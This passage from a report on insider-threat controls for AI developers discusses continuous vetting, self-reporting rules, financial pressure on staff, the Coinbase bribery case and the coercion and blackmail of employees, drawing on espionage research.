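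Much of the delay comes from the computer system. The government began building a new one, the National Background Investigation Services, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now aims to finish by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, and older systems run the vetting until then. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress, Czyz (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office, said that a third of the agencies her office had surveyed reported that these delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The completion date for the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

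An AI developer would have a few hundred people to check rather than four million, so it should avoid problems of this size, though it would still need people to read the alerts.

### How many alerts, and what becomes of them

The number of alerts that need review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. For later quarters, Jones measured the bars on a government chart without printed values and estimated a peak of about 125,000 in the summer of 2025, followed by roughly 50,000 and 53,000 in the next two full quarters. The same method reproduces the auditors' figures, which is some reason to trust it. The council has not explained the drop, and enrolment did not fall. Agencies may have changed the thresholds or worked through a batch of old records, but these explanations are guesses.

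Jones gives a rate of 1.13 new alerts per hundred enrolled people per quarter at the end of 2025, or about 4.5 per hundred a year. At that rate, a company that applied the same checks to 30 people with access to its model weights would see one or two alerts a year, and a company with 300 such people would see 13 or 14. Engineers at AI companies probably have fewer money troubles than the average federal worker but travel abroad more, so their true rate could be higher or lower.

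More alerts now lead to investigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, adding to DCSA's backlog of other cases.

Alert figures depend heavily on what an agency counts, as those from the Department of Homeland Security illustrate. Jamison reported that the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92 per cent of them low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. But only 336,792 people were enrolled, according to the department's slides for the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, so 500,000 alerts would mean about three for every two people in three months. Across the government the rate of new alerts was about one for every hundred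 people. The department may have counted every raw match, including repeats and facts it already knew, or the number may be wrong. The 13 days may cover only an initial review, since the average time to adjudicate an alert in the March slides ranged from about 15 to 71 days across different parts of the department.

The quarterly reports do not include the number of alerts that end with someone losing access. The nearest figure came from Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews contractors' cases before the government can deny or revoke a clearance. He told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure includes new applicants, and an application or reinvestigation is a different starting point from an alert, so it cannot show what share of alerts prove serious.

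His office also reviewed 1,024 formal statements of reasons for denying or revoking a clearance over the previous year. It rejected 90 of them, about one in eleven, because they were factually or legally inaccurate. Government staff had already investigated those cases and written them up, so mistakes are likely to be at least as common in raw alerts, which nobody has examined.

An alert can also hold back an employee's career before anyone reaches a decision on it. LaToya Coleman, of the defence contractor MANTECH, told the committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' own security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts.

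### What staff must report themselves

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, took effect in June 2017 and sets out what people with clearances or sensitive positions must report. The duties grow with the level of access. Everyone must report unofficial foreign travel, contact with a foreign intelligence service, and close continuing relationships with foreign nationals. People with access to Secret material must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. At Top Secret level, the duties extend to foreign bank accounts and property, marriage, new cohabitants, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance.

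The directive sets clear thresholds, while SEAD 4, the set of guidelines for adjudicators, relies on judgement. An engineer who has missed four monthly payments is close to the 120-day threshold and can tell when she has to report her debts without deciding whether they are "serious". Reporting even a welcome change, such as a $10,000 inheritance, early on prevents later questions about where the money came from.

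Staff also have to report certain things about one another, including unexplained wealth, heavy debt, drug misuse, criminal conduct and unwillingness to follow security rules. This formalises reporting by colleagues and managers, and it requires difficult judgements. For most employees, it is much harder to tell whether a co-worker's new car counts as unexplained wealth than to recognise a stolen laptop.

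Continuous vetting has not replaced these reporting duties. Jones notes that someone who relies on automated checks to find a foreign contact has still failed to report it, and that a reviewer will see an alert differently if the person has already disclosed the matter.

Nobody has published a good measure of how many people comply with the duty to report. The Performance Accountability Council does count alerts that brought new information separately from alerts about matters that the person or a third party had already reported. Jones's estimates of around 50,000 alerts a quarter cover only new information, which nobody had reported to the agencies. Not all of these alerts involved a breach of duty. An alert can arrive within a day of an arrest, before the employee has had a chance to report it, and some matters that trigger an alert do not have to be reported.

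The figures also do not cover changes that leave no record. If a cleared employee receives an offer of money from a stranger and keeps quiet, no database will show that a report is missing. Compliance is therefore unknown for the matters where self-reporting is needed most.

The government launched an online portal in early 2026 and planned to let people submit their own reports through it by September. Douglas Cameron, a participant in the NISPPAC meeting, worried that this would leave company security officers out of the process. These officers currently help staff give complete and accurate reports, and they learn of problems themselves. If reports go straight to the government, the employer might never hear of them. DCSA had not answered Cameron when the committee published its minutes.

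### Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and defence suppliers

American nuclear power stations rely on people watching one another as well as on records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers everyone who can enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, and anyone who could affect its safety or security electronically, including remotely. That last group makes the rule unusually relevant to an AI company whose most valuable asset is a file of model weights.

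The rule required each operator to run a behavioural observation programme that trained staff to recognise conduct that might point to a risk, including a threat of sabotage. Staff had to report such conduct. They also had to promptly report their own arrests, criminal charges and court appearances, apart from minor matters such as parking fines. A supervisor reviewed each person every year. The operator repeated the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three years for people in the most critical jobs.

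The nuclear rule combined a records check every five years with a yearly review and everyday observation. If changes are spread evenly over time, the records check alone leaves a change undiscovered for two and a half years on average. The yearly review cuts that to six months if the supervisor spots the change, and a colleague may notice it within days. Observation depends on seeing people regularly, though, and a control room supervisor sees operators much more than a manager at an AI company sees an engineer who works from home.

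Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens follow a similar pattern. American rules on "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government controls, place a few in Tier 1, among them the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Since 2012, 42 CFR 73.11 has required laboratories with Tier 1 material to assess a person's suitability before giving access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Each laboratory must have procedures for staff to report on themselves and their colleagues, and must train staff to use them. The FBI separately checks each person against government databases, which can reveal problems the laboratory doesn't know about. An approval lasts no more than three years.

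Britain takes a different approach with companies that supply its armed forces, checking whether the employer meets its responsibilities. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* sets out a Personnel Reliability Framework for companies that sponsor staff for national security vetting. The centre, hosted by the Ministry of Defence, began bringing companies into the scheme in late 2021 and assesses the companies, rather than individual staff, on a three-year cycle. UK Security Vetting says it may review, suspend or withdraw a person's clearance between formal reviews if the organisation no longer has confidence in them.

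The framework covers seven subjects, including leadership, risk assessment, monitoring, investigations and culture. Its central idea is the aftercare that Martin and Mercer describe. A company must keep a register of everyone it has sponsored and the aftercare each has received. Its human resources and welfare staff must work with its security staff to handle incidents and identify risks. The board must oversee the work, and the Industry Security Assurance Centre recommends a full review of personnel risks at least twice a year.

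Several of these requirements address the failure that the CPNI study found, where one department knew of troubling behaviour and did not tell the others. A company must also apply the framework to subcontractors' staff whom it has sponsored, and keep track of people with clearances who are between contracts. An AI developer with outside engineers in its data centres would need something similar. A visiting assessor can establish that a register exists and that meetings take place, but it is harder to check whether managers would notice a change in someone's life.

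Under a regime that began in March 2016, British banks have to reassess staff in roles that could cause significant harm at least once a year, and certify that they are fit and proper to do them. The assessment covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each certificate records which firm made the decision and when, though a manager with many to sign may treat them as a formality.

### What a private employer can use

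A company without government help can use some of these channels in full, others only in part.

| Channel | What a private employer can do | What needs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Rescreening | Repeat identity, court, employment and credit checks, where the law allows | Intelligence and terrorism databases; official interviews for a clearance |
| Continuous vetting | Buy commercial monitoring of some court, credit and other public records | FBI fingerprint notifications for most employers; terrorism and border records |
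| Self-reporting | Write duties into contracts and policy, and decide who receives reports | Nothing, though reports of foreign approaches may call for official advice |
| Colleagues and managers | Train staff, run a confidential channel and hold regular reviews | Nothing |

The American limits are narrower for companies with classified contracts. According to Jamison, about 948,000 employees of private contractors, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, are in the government's continuous vetting system. An AI developer that works on classified projects may therefore have some staff whose records the government already searches. Those staff may not be the ones with access to its model weights, because clearances depend on a need to see government secrets.

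An employer may not learn what the government knows even about staff with clearances. DCSA handles the alerts and makes the decision. Contractors have long wanted a policy on sharing insider threat information with the companies concerned, and Coleman told NISPPAC in March 2026 that the policy had been in development for more than three years. An ODNI representative replied that officials had agreed on the wording and sent it to the Director of National Intelligence for signature.

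## Financial pressure

Debt is one of the easier changes in a staff member's circumstances for an employer to look up, because lenders and courts keep records of it. But people who betray an employer for money have various motives, and only some of these people are in debt.

### Need, greed, grievance and outside offers

A person in financial need cannot meet their obligations, either because debt has built up slowly, as it does on a credit card, or because of a sudden event such as redundancy or a fall in the value of their house. A greedy person wants more money but has no debts to pay. Someone with a grievance over pay believes their employer has cheated or undervalued them, and may regard theft as collecting what they are owed. An inducement is an offer from an outsider, who may approach an employee who had never considered selling anything.

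| Motive | Record it may leave | What probably leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Missed payments, court judgments, bankruptcy | Loans from friends; losses that savings still cover |
| Greed | Unexplained spending, usually after the theft | The wish for more money |
| Grievance over pay | Complaints and appeals in the employer's own files | Resentment the person keeps private |
| Outside offer | The person's own report, or a message on a company system | Offers made face to face or on a private phone |

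Spies often have mixed motives. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, said he started spying to get $50,000 to clear his debts. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, quotes a later interview in which he said of the money, "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." He received at least $1 million, more than any other spy in the study who began in the 1980s, so his debts can't explain why he carried on.

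Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was passing information to a Chinese government contact, gradually cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Kuo took him to restaurants and to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and held out the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen pleaded guilty in 2008 and was sentenced to 57 months. A credit check might have shown little wrong, since Kuo was covering the gambling. Herbig cites research on recruiters who begin with a small favour that the other person feels obliged to return. A rule that staff must report gifts could catch this kind of recruitment much earlier than a search for debts.

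### Money as a motive for espionage

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and grouped them by when they began.

| Began | People | Money was the only or main motive | Money was among the motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 60% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 78% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 55% |

The last column shows the share of people in each group who had any money motive. Herbig's summary gives 28 per cent for the latest group, but that is money's share of all the motives she recorded, and many people had several. The decline since the 1980s is partly due to the kinds of cases she included. The latest group has more leakers, more people who broke export laws, and more people who put another country or cause first.

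A money motive doesn't imply financial trouble. Reports mentioned trouble with debt for 68 of the 209 people, or 33 per cent, and greed for 17 per cent. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying in only 16 cases, and conflict at work or with another person in another 16. Herbig relied on published sources with many gaps, and her coders had to judge motives from a distance, so these figures could be too low. Her study also has no comparison group of honest colleagues.

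The US clearance guidelines also treat unexplained wealth as a warning sign. Herbig found reports of it during the espionage for 21 per cent of the offenders. Noticing it can help end espionage that lasts for years, as many cases did, but would probably come too late to protect model weights. Many spies also gain no new wealth. Among people in the latest group whose payment is known, 68 per cent received nothing. Across all three groups, about half of the unpaid were caught before they could pass anything on, and another quarter acted out of conviction and did not ask for money.

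### Does hardship lead to misconduct?

The argument for checking the finances of trusted staff has four premises:

1. Hardship raises the chance of misconduct.
2. Hardship shows in records.
3. The employer can see the records in time.
4. Acting on them lowers the risk.

All four have to hold for the checks to prevent a theft. The best evidence for the first comes from financial advisers, whose work gives them access to other people's savings.

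*Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen, 2021) used advisers' home addresses to follow the same people over time. It compared each adviser with others who worked at the same firm and lived in the same ZIP code, and found that misconduct rose when housing returns fell.

House prices are useful because an adviser does not control them. A simple comparison of people with and without debts is weak evidence that debt causes misconduct. A careless or dishonest person may be more likely both to run up debts and to cheat customers, and misconduct can itself lead to debt if someone loses their job over it. Following each adviser over time removes the influence of fixed character traits. Comparing advisers with their colleagues and neighbours removes much of the influence of a firm's sales culture or a struggling local economy.

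Customers often live near their adviser, so a fall in local house prices may hurt both, and people who have just lost money may be quicker to complain. Dimmock and colleagues therefore looked separately at customers in other states, whose homes were in different markets. The advisers' housing returns still explained misconduct against these customers.

The link was stronger among advisers who found it harder to borrow, which fits the idea that some people misbehave because they have no better way to raise money. It was also stronger among those who risked less damage to their careers if caught, so the prospect of losing a good career seems to restrain people even under strain. The working-paper version of *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* attributes part of the increase to wilful acts such as churning (trading excessively in a customer's account to earn commissions), so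 carelessness caused by worry does not explain all of it.

This is good evidence that financial loss causes some misconduct among advisers, but weaker evidence about theft by engineers. An adviser can make money from misconduct through ordinary work, by recommending one more trade, whereas an engineer who copied model weights would have to find a buyer and do something that is hard to pass off as routine. Even if hardship greatly increased the risk of theft, nearly everyone would remain honest. For example, if one employee in 1,000 would steal in a given year and hardship doubled that risk, 998 of every 1,000 employees in hardship would still steal nothing.

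Hardship early in life may have a different effect. *Forged by hard times* (Law and Zuo, 2021) found that advisers who started work during a recession were significantly less likely to commit misconduct throughout their careers. Differences in their characteristics, first jobs and opportunities did not fully explain the result. An employer that cites the house-price study should therefore apply it to sudden losses and not treat a poor background as a risk.

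### What credit histories predict

Jeremy Bernerth of Louisiana State University and colleagues found that poor credit scores did not correlate with theft or other deviant behaviour at work, according to *Researchers find link between personality and credit scores* (2011). About 200 people completed a personality survey, the researchers obtained their credit scores, and each person's boss evaluated their performance, Bernerth explained in an article carried by the New Economy Project, a New York campaign group.

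Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer analysed the credit reports of 178 employees of a large financial services organisation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring* reports that they found no relationship between credit history and either performance ratings or the likelihood of a misconduct citation. They suggested that credit history reflects many things outside a person's control, as well as errors. Another researcher, Weaver, studied productivity rather than theft. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that he found no significant relationship between productivity and the part of credit status tied to a person's lasting character.

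These studies are too small to show much about serious theft. If 1 per cent of employees stole something important, a sample of 178 would contain about two thieves, too few for any method to reliably link theft to credit history. Supervisors also can't report misconduct they don't know about. The studies are better evidence about everyday misconduct, which is more common, and they give employers little reason to rely on credit scores to predict it.

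The two lines of research are compatible. A credit score summarises years of borrowing and repayment, including misfortunes that ended long ago, while the house-price study measured a person's recent loss. If recent losses matter and old ones mostly don't, an employer would learn more from a sudden change in someone's finances than from a low score. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether changes in credit records predict theft.

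The evidence on past misconduct is clearer. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 per cent of US financial advisers had misconduct records, and that those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. An employer with limited time would do better to read its own disciplinary files carefully than to buy credit scores.

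### Highly paid staff

The second premise, that hardship shows in records, fits ordinary consumer debt. It fits less well at an AI company, where some people with access to the weights earn very large sums and much of their pay may be in shares. Employees usually gain full ownership of their shares in stages over several years, and if the company is private, they may be able to sell only when it arranges a sale. An engineer could have $3 million on paper and still struggle to find $60,000 for the tax on stock options she has exercised, even though her credit file would probably look excellent.

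Some people borrow against their shares instead of selling them. If the share price falls, the lender on one of these margin loans can demand more security or quick repayment. A sharp fall could leave a wealthy person in urgent need of money within days. Margin loans usually do not appear in credit files, so the first sign in the records might be a missed payment on something else.

Vesting dates affect employees' incentives in a way that outside records don't show. Someone due to receive a large block of shares in two months has a strong reason to behave until then and a weaker one afterwards. If the company dismisses them a week before the shares vest, they may feel robbed. The finding about advisers with less career risk suggests that valuable shares and good prospects protect an employer for as long as the employee expects to keep them. The company already has the vesting dates in its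 payroll system, so it doesn't need to search anyone's private records.

Offers from rival companies are routine, and nearly all are lawful, because a rival wants the employee's skill and can hire them openly. A rival with a strong model of its own has less to gain from stolen weights and could lose a great deal in court. A state that cannot train such a model has more to gain and less to fear from a lawsuit, and it could pay more than any salary. A buyer who valued a copy of GPT-4 at only a tenth of its reported training cost could offer $7.8 million. Receiving or refusing such an offer creates no debt, so a check for debt would not detect it.

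A debt check therefore mainly detects financial need that has already led to missed payments. It may be more informative about lower-paid people with access, such as data-centre contractors or storage administrators.

Timing weakens the argument further. Herbig describes how a personal problem often builds over months until a final event, such as another lawyer's bill in a divorce, pushes the person to act. If the build-up lasts six months, a yearly check falls within it half the time.

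A rough calculation combines these points. Debt trouble appeared in a third of Herbig's cases. If three-quarters of those debts showed in records, a yearly check found half of the recorded debts in time, and the employer's response worked in half of the cases found, the checks would prevent a third × three-quarters × a half × a half of all cases, which is one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Continuous vetting that found every recorded debt in time would double that to one in eight. Only the first fraction comes from data, and those data cover spies, most of whom were government staff. But the other three fractions would have to be very high before debt checks stopped more than a small share of thefts.

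### The Coinbase bribery

In 2025, criminals stole customer data from the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by bribing customer support workers. Coinbase (2025) told US regulators that the intruder appeared to have paid multiple contractors or employees outside the United States to collect information from systems they used for their jobs. The company received an email demanding money on 11 May and disclosed the theft four days later.

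Some of those staff worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs support centres for technology firms. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reported that TaskUs had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that in January it had laid off 226 staff who worked for Coinbase in Indore, India. TaskUs believed that a wider criminal campaign had recruited the two and affected other companies serving the same client. A source said that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. That is more than India's average output per person, but Sergio Garcia, who runs a crypto investigations company, said that low wages often made such staff easier to bribe.

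According to Fortune (2025), a civil complaint by customers alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account and that one TaskUs employee sometimes took as many as 200 in a day. The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders took part. No court has established these claims, and TaskUs had said that those in an earlier customer lawsuit were without merit. If the alleged price is correct, one photograph was worth between 29 and 40 per cent of a month's pay, and 200 photographs would have brought in $40,000, at least four and a half years' pay.

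The thieves took names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, but not passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency. They used this information to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. A filing in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected. Coinbase first estimated the cost at between $180 million and $400 million. Its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), records $311.2 million paid during 2025 in customer reimbursements and direct legal costs.

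The public accounts don't indicate that the bribed staff were in debt. A credit search shows debts, so it would not have revealed their low pay or the bribe offers. Months before the extortion email arrived, Coinbase's security monitoring detected staff opening records without a business need, and the company dismissed them. The data had already been taken by then, as model weights would have been in a similar theft.

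In its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to affected customers, Coinbase said it would open a support centre in the United States, tighten security controls and monitoring at every location, and spend more on detecting insider threats. It refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attacker's arrest and conviction. It also cut ties with the TaskUs staff involved and with other overseas agents. The letter does not mention support workers' pay or help for staff in difficulty, though moving work to the United States would presumably raise wages.

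Coinbase later required staff with access to sensitive systems to be US citizens and to give fingerprints. According to the news site BeInCrypto, this was a response to North Korean infiltration, not to the bribery. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported that Coinbase's chief executive said in December 2025 that authorities in India had arrested a former support agent. Coinbase has also confirmed a separate incident in which a contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 customers. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* raised the possibility of a bribe but gave no evidence of one.

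An AI developer should consider what this case implies for its contractors, since it may know little about how their employer pays or treats them. It can limit what each contractor can copy and write pay and reporting standards into the contract. A bribe that is large relative to a support worker's wage may be trivial to an engineer, but someone who wants a leading model's weights can offer more.

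### Help for staff in difficulty

Employers can also try to reduce the pressure through hardship loans, confidential debt advice and quick settlement of pay disputes. Unlike surveillance, this help gives staff a reason to report problems that don't appear in any record. For example, an engineer with a large tax bill is much more likely to mention it if her employer could lend her $60,000 than if the only response would be to remove her access.

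The evidence that helping staff with money problems and pay disputes prevents theft is indirect. The house-price study found a stronger effect among advisers who had trouble borrowing, which suggests that access to credit might prevent some misconduct. Resolving pay disputes may also help, since conflict set off as many of Herbig's cases as immediate financial crisis did, although she counts personal conflicts along with those at work. NPSA's warning about ineffective grievance procedures also supports this. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing theft among similar staff who were and weren't offered such help. A trial would be hard to run because serious theft is so rare that even a large company might see none in either group. A company could instead measure whether people ask for help earlier, and how often it first hears about a debt from the employee rather than from a records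 search.

A hardship loan that falls due the day someone leaves could trap them in the job or create a crisis when they resign, so they should be able to keep repaying it on the same schedule after they leave. Debt advisers should work separately from the security team and tell staff in advance about the few things they would have to pass on, such as a bribe offer. Staff who report an offer should not lose pay or a vesting date while the company investigates.

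Staff with large holdings of unsold shares may benefit more from regular chances to sell some of them than from debt advice. A company can also ask staff to disclose loans secured on its shares, since credit checks usually miss margin loans. Pay disputes need a deadline and a decision by someone other than the manager involved. The rules on what happens to departing employees' shares should be in writing before a dispute arises.

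## Coercion

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm to them or to people they care about. Fair pay and debt advice make a bribe less tempting, but they don't help an employee whose daughter has been kidnapped. Someone under threat may not want money, may have no grievance and may have done nothing wrong, so most of the signs that an employer watches for will be missing.

### One request made five ways

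Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which separates it from persuasion and manipulation. According to Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), most recent philosophers follow an approach that Robert Nozick laid out in 1969, in which coercion is pressure that one person puts on another's will through threats.

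The pressure view suggests testing for coercion by comparing what will happen to someone who refuses with what would have happened if nobody had asked. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves the person who refuses worse off, because the person asking will make sure of it.

Suppose that five strangers ask the engineer from the earlier example for a copy of her company's model weights.

| The stranger's approach | What she loses by refusing | What to call it |
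|---|---|---|
| Offers $500,000 | Nothing she already had | Inducement |
| Says the model would help defend the country where she grew up | Nothing, apart from some peace of mind | Persuasion, or deception if the story is false |
| Threatens to reveal an old addiction | Her privacy and, she fears, her job | Coercion (blackmail) |
| Threatens to harm her father abroad | Her father's safety | Coercion |
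| Cites a law that obliges citizens to help the intelligence services | Whatever penalty the state can impose | Legal compulsion |

Once a staff member has accepted a first payment, the payer can coerce her by threatening to report that she took it.

An appeal to patriotism can rest on a false story. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst whose gambling Tai Shen Kuo paid for, believed that his information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was working for a contact in mainland China. Herbig calls this a "false flag" operation. Kuo deceived Bergersen and didn't need to threaten him, so a warning about such tricks might have helped, though it wouldn't help someone who is being coerced through a hostage.

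The law is the hardest of the five to classify. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. A state can punish people who refuse, so by the refusal test its demand looks like any other threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have seen law enforcement as one of the clearest uses of coercion, but have thought it justified because it lets strangers cooperate and live in peace.

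Legal compulsion should still have a separate name. A law applies to a whole class of people, so its existence doesn't show that any official has asked a particular engineer for anything, or that she would agree. It also loses much of its force outside the state's territory, unless the state can reach her relatives or property. If an official mentions the law and then mentions her father, the official is threatening her father. An employer that assumes such a threat from her passport alone is judging her by nationality without examining the risk.

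Anderson prefers an "enforcement" account, based on the coercer's power to enforce a demand, as states and violent groups can. That account seems to suit laws and kidnappings better than blackmail, since a blackmailer may have no power beyond one embarrassing photograph. An employer has to worry about blackmail too, so the pressure view is more useful here.

### A suitable person under threat

An employee who meets every suitability criterion in the morning can be taking orders from a kidnapper by the afternoon, with no change in their honesty, debts or loyalties. A reviewer who approved them that morning based on their file would have made the right decision.

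Employers can't reliably select staff who would refuse a coercer's demands, because no known test identifies such people. A company also may not want to hire someone who would let a child die to protect model weights. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), a security company's study of violent cryptocurrency thefts, observes that most victims will abandon security procedures if they believe a loved one is in immediate danger. Hiring only people without close family would be unfair to everyone else, and coercers could still threaten the friends of those hired.

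If nearly everyone would give in to a bad enough threat, an employer cannot choose between people by asking whether they would. It can ask whether someone is much more exposed than their colleagues, as the engineer would be if her father depended on officials of a state that wanted the weights. It can also ask whether the person would report a threat, which depends partly on their honesty and partly on how the company treated the last employee who came forward.

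A threat changes what the employer should do, because it is then dangerous for the threatened person to have sole access to anything valuable, however admirable they are. But Kiener points out that people are normally not to blame, or are at least less to blame, for what others coerce them into doing. The employer can therefore withdraw the person's access while keeping them on full pay, and record the reason as a threat, with no finding against them. The reason for withdrawing access ends when the threat does, though the same coercer may return to someone who gave way once.

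Protection against coercion therefore depends mostly on how the company designs the job, which determines how much any one person can hand over. Suitability checks can reveal a little about a person's exposure to coercion and their candour.

### "Anyone who can be blackmailed is unsuitable"

Blackmail has a longer history in suitability decisions than kidnapping, and a simple rule about it sounds like common sense. The rule needs four premises:

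1. The person has a secret that would hurt them if it came out.
2. A hostile outsider can discover it.
3. The person would sooner betray the employer than let it come out.
4. Keeping the person away from sensitive work is the best way to deal with the risk.

Almost everyone has a secret. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that any personal secret makes a person vulnerable. Outsiders can discover some secrets, such as those in court records, much more easily than others, such as old regrets.

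Excluding people with a compromising secret assumes that they would betray their employer if blackmailed. This is a guess about behaviour, and the employer's own policy affects whether it is right. Someone being blackmailed can also refuse, tell the people they are hiding the secret from, or report the blackmailer. But if the employer dismisses anyone with that secret, they would lose their job by reporting the blackmailer, who can then threaten them with dismissal as well as embarrassment. Exclusion therefore makes blackmail more effective against everyone who gets in by hiding the secret, which weakens the case that exclusion is the best remedy.

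The US government applied the rule to gay people for about four decades. In 1950, the Senate's Subcommittee on Investigations set out to consider "reasons why their employment by the Government is undesirable", assuming from the start that it was. In 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a ground for removal. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Security Clearances* (1995), agencies used that wording to classify gay employees as security risks and dismiss them.

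The rules loosened slowly. A federal court held in *Norton v. Macy* (1969) that the government could not dismiss someone for immoral conduct unless the conduct demonstrably affected their work. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission stopped agencies from refusing to employ people because of their sexual orientation, but GAO found that guidance on clearances stayed vague or restrictive until the early 1990s. A judge ruled in 1987 in favour of three members of High Tech Gays, a group of Silicon Valley employees, who had lost out on clearances under a policy of extra scrutiny, but higher courts regularly reversed such rulings. The National Security Agency began allowing some gay people access to its most sensitive material in 1988, and AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), an article from the US diplomats' association, says that the CIA stopped treating orientation alone as grounds for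 refusal at about the same time.

The Defense Department had meanwhile asked PERSEREC, its personnel security research centre, to look at the evidence. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991) reviewed the legal, biological and social science literature and found few data to support the belief that being gay makes a person unreliable, disloyal or untrustworthy. It concluded that gay people posed no greater blackmail risk than anyone else, provided that they could safely disclose their orientation. It recommended deciding each case on its facts, and monitoring investigators and adjudicators because many of them probably shared the public's prejudices.

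Sarbin's literature review showed that the government had excluded people for decades without the evidence it needed, although a shortage of data does not prove that two groups carry identical risks. GAO later reached a similar view and reported no clear link between sexual orientation and espionage. Its auditors examined 129 of the 2,526 cases in which eight agencies had denied, revoked or suspended clearances in the 1993 fiscal year, and found none decided on the basis of sexual orientation. They chose the files by judgement and could not reach people unwilling to talk, so they may have missed some cases.

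By then agencies had shifted their concern from applicants' sexual orientation to its concealment. The Defense Department still required an applicant's family and co-workers to know that the applicant was gay, and could otherwise refuse a clearance because of the risk of blackmail. This removed a blackmailer's leverage by making the applicant disclose what the blackmailer would have threatened to reveal. For someone with a hostile family, disclosure could be as harmful as blackmail.

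In August 1995, President Clinton issued *Executive Order 12968* (1995). The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that it added sexual orientation to the non-discrimination clause for access to classified material, and that it barred any inference about a person's eligibility "solely on the basis of the sexual orientation of the employee". Under the current clearance guidelines, an adjudicator can still consider sexual behaviour that exposes someone to coercion.

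The fear of blackmail had some basis. Herbig identifies the threat to reveal someone's sexual orientation as one of the two most common pressures in the early espionage cases that involved coercion. Herbig explains that this threat largely disappeared because growing legal and social acceptance made exposure less harmful. The objection to exclusion would predict that the threat would weaken as the penalties did.

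Telling an employer about a secret does not always remove the risk of blackmail. Someone hiding an affair from a spouse can tell the security team everything and still fear that the spouse will find out. The employer can only promise that they will not lose their job over it. Asking who a person is hiding a secret from, and what would happen to them if that person found out, is more useful than asking whether they have a secret.

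### Coercion in the espionage record

Herbig's 209 cases also give the best available count of how often spies acted under threat.

| Began | People | Coercion was the only or main motive | Coercion was among the motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 |

Coercion played some part in 11 of the 209 cases, about 5 per cent, and was not the main motive for any of the 141 people who began after 1979. A wish to please someone such as a lover, relative or handler played a part in 40. The other common pressure in the early cases was a threat to relatives in Eastern Europe, which ended when the Iron Curtain fell.

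Herbig's coding of motives could overcount or undercount coercion. A spy facing prison has reason to claim that somebody forced them. But a victim who gave in and a coercer who got what they wanted both have reason to keep quiet, so successful coercion may never reach a court or a newspaper.

If investigators caught coerced spies only a third as often as other spies, the 11 known cases would represent 33, compared with 198 others, and coercion would account for one case in seven. Nobody knows the real ratio. Even a fairly modest correction for missed cases would make coercion too common to ignore, though only a very large one would make it the usual cause of espionage.

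Herbig, whose cases end in 2015, thought it conceivable that terrorists with international reach would bring new, violent forms of coercion. Threats of violence have since become much more common in cryptocurrency theft, which Herbig didn't study.

### Families as hostages

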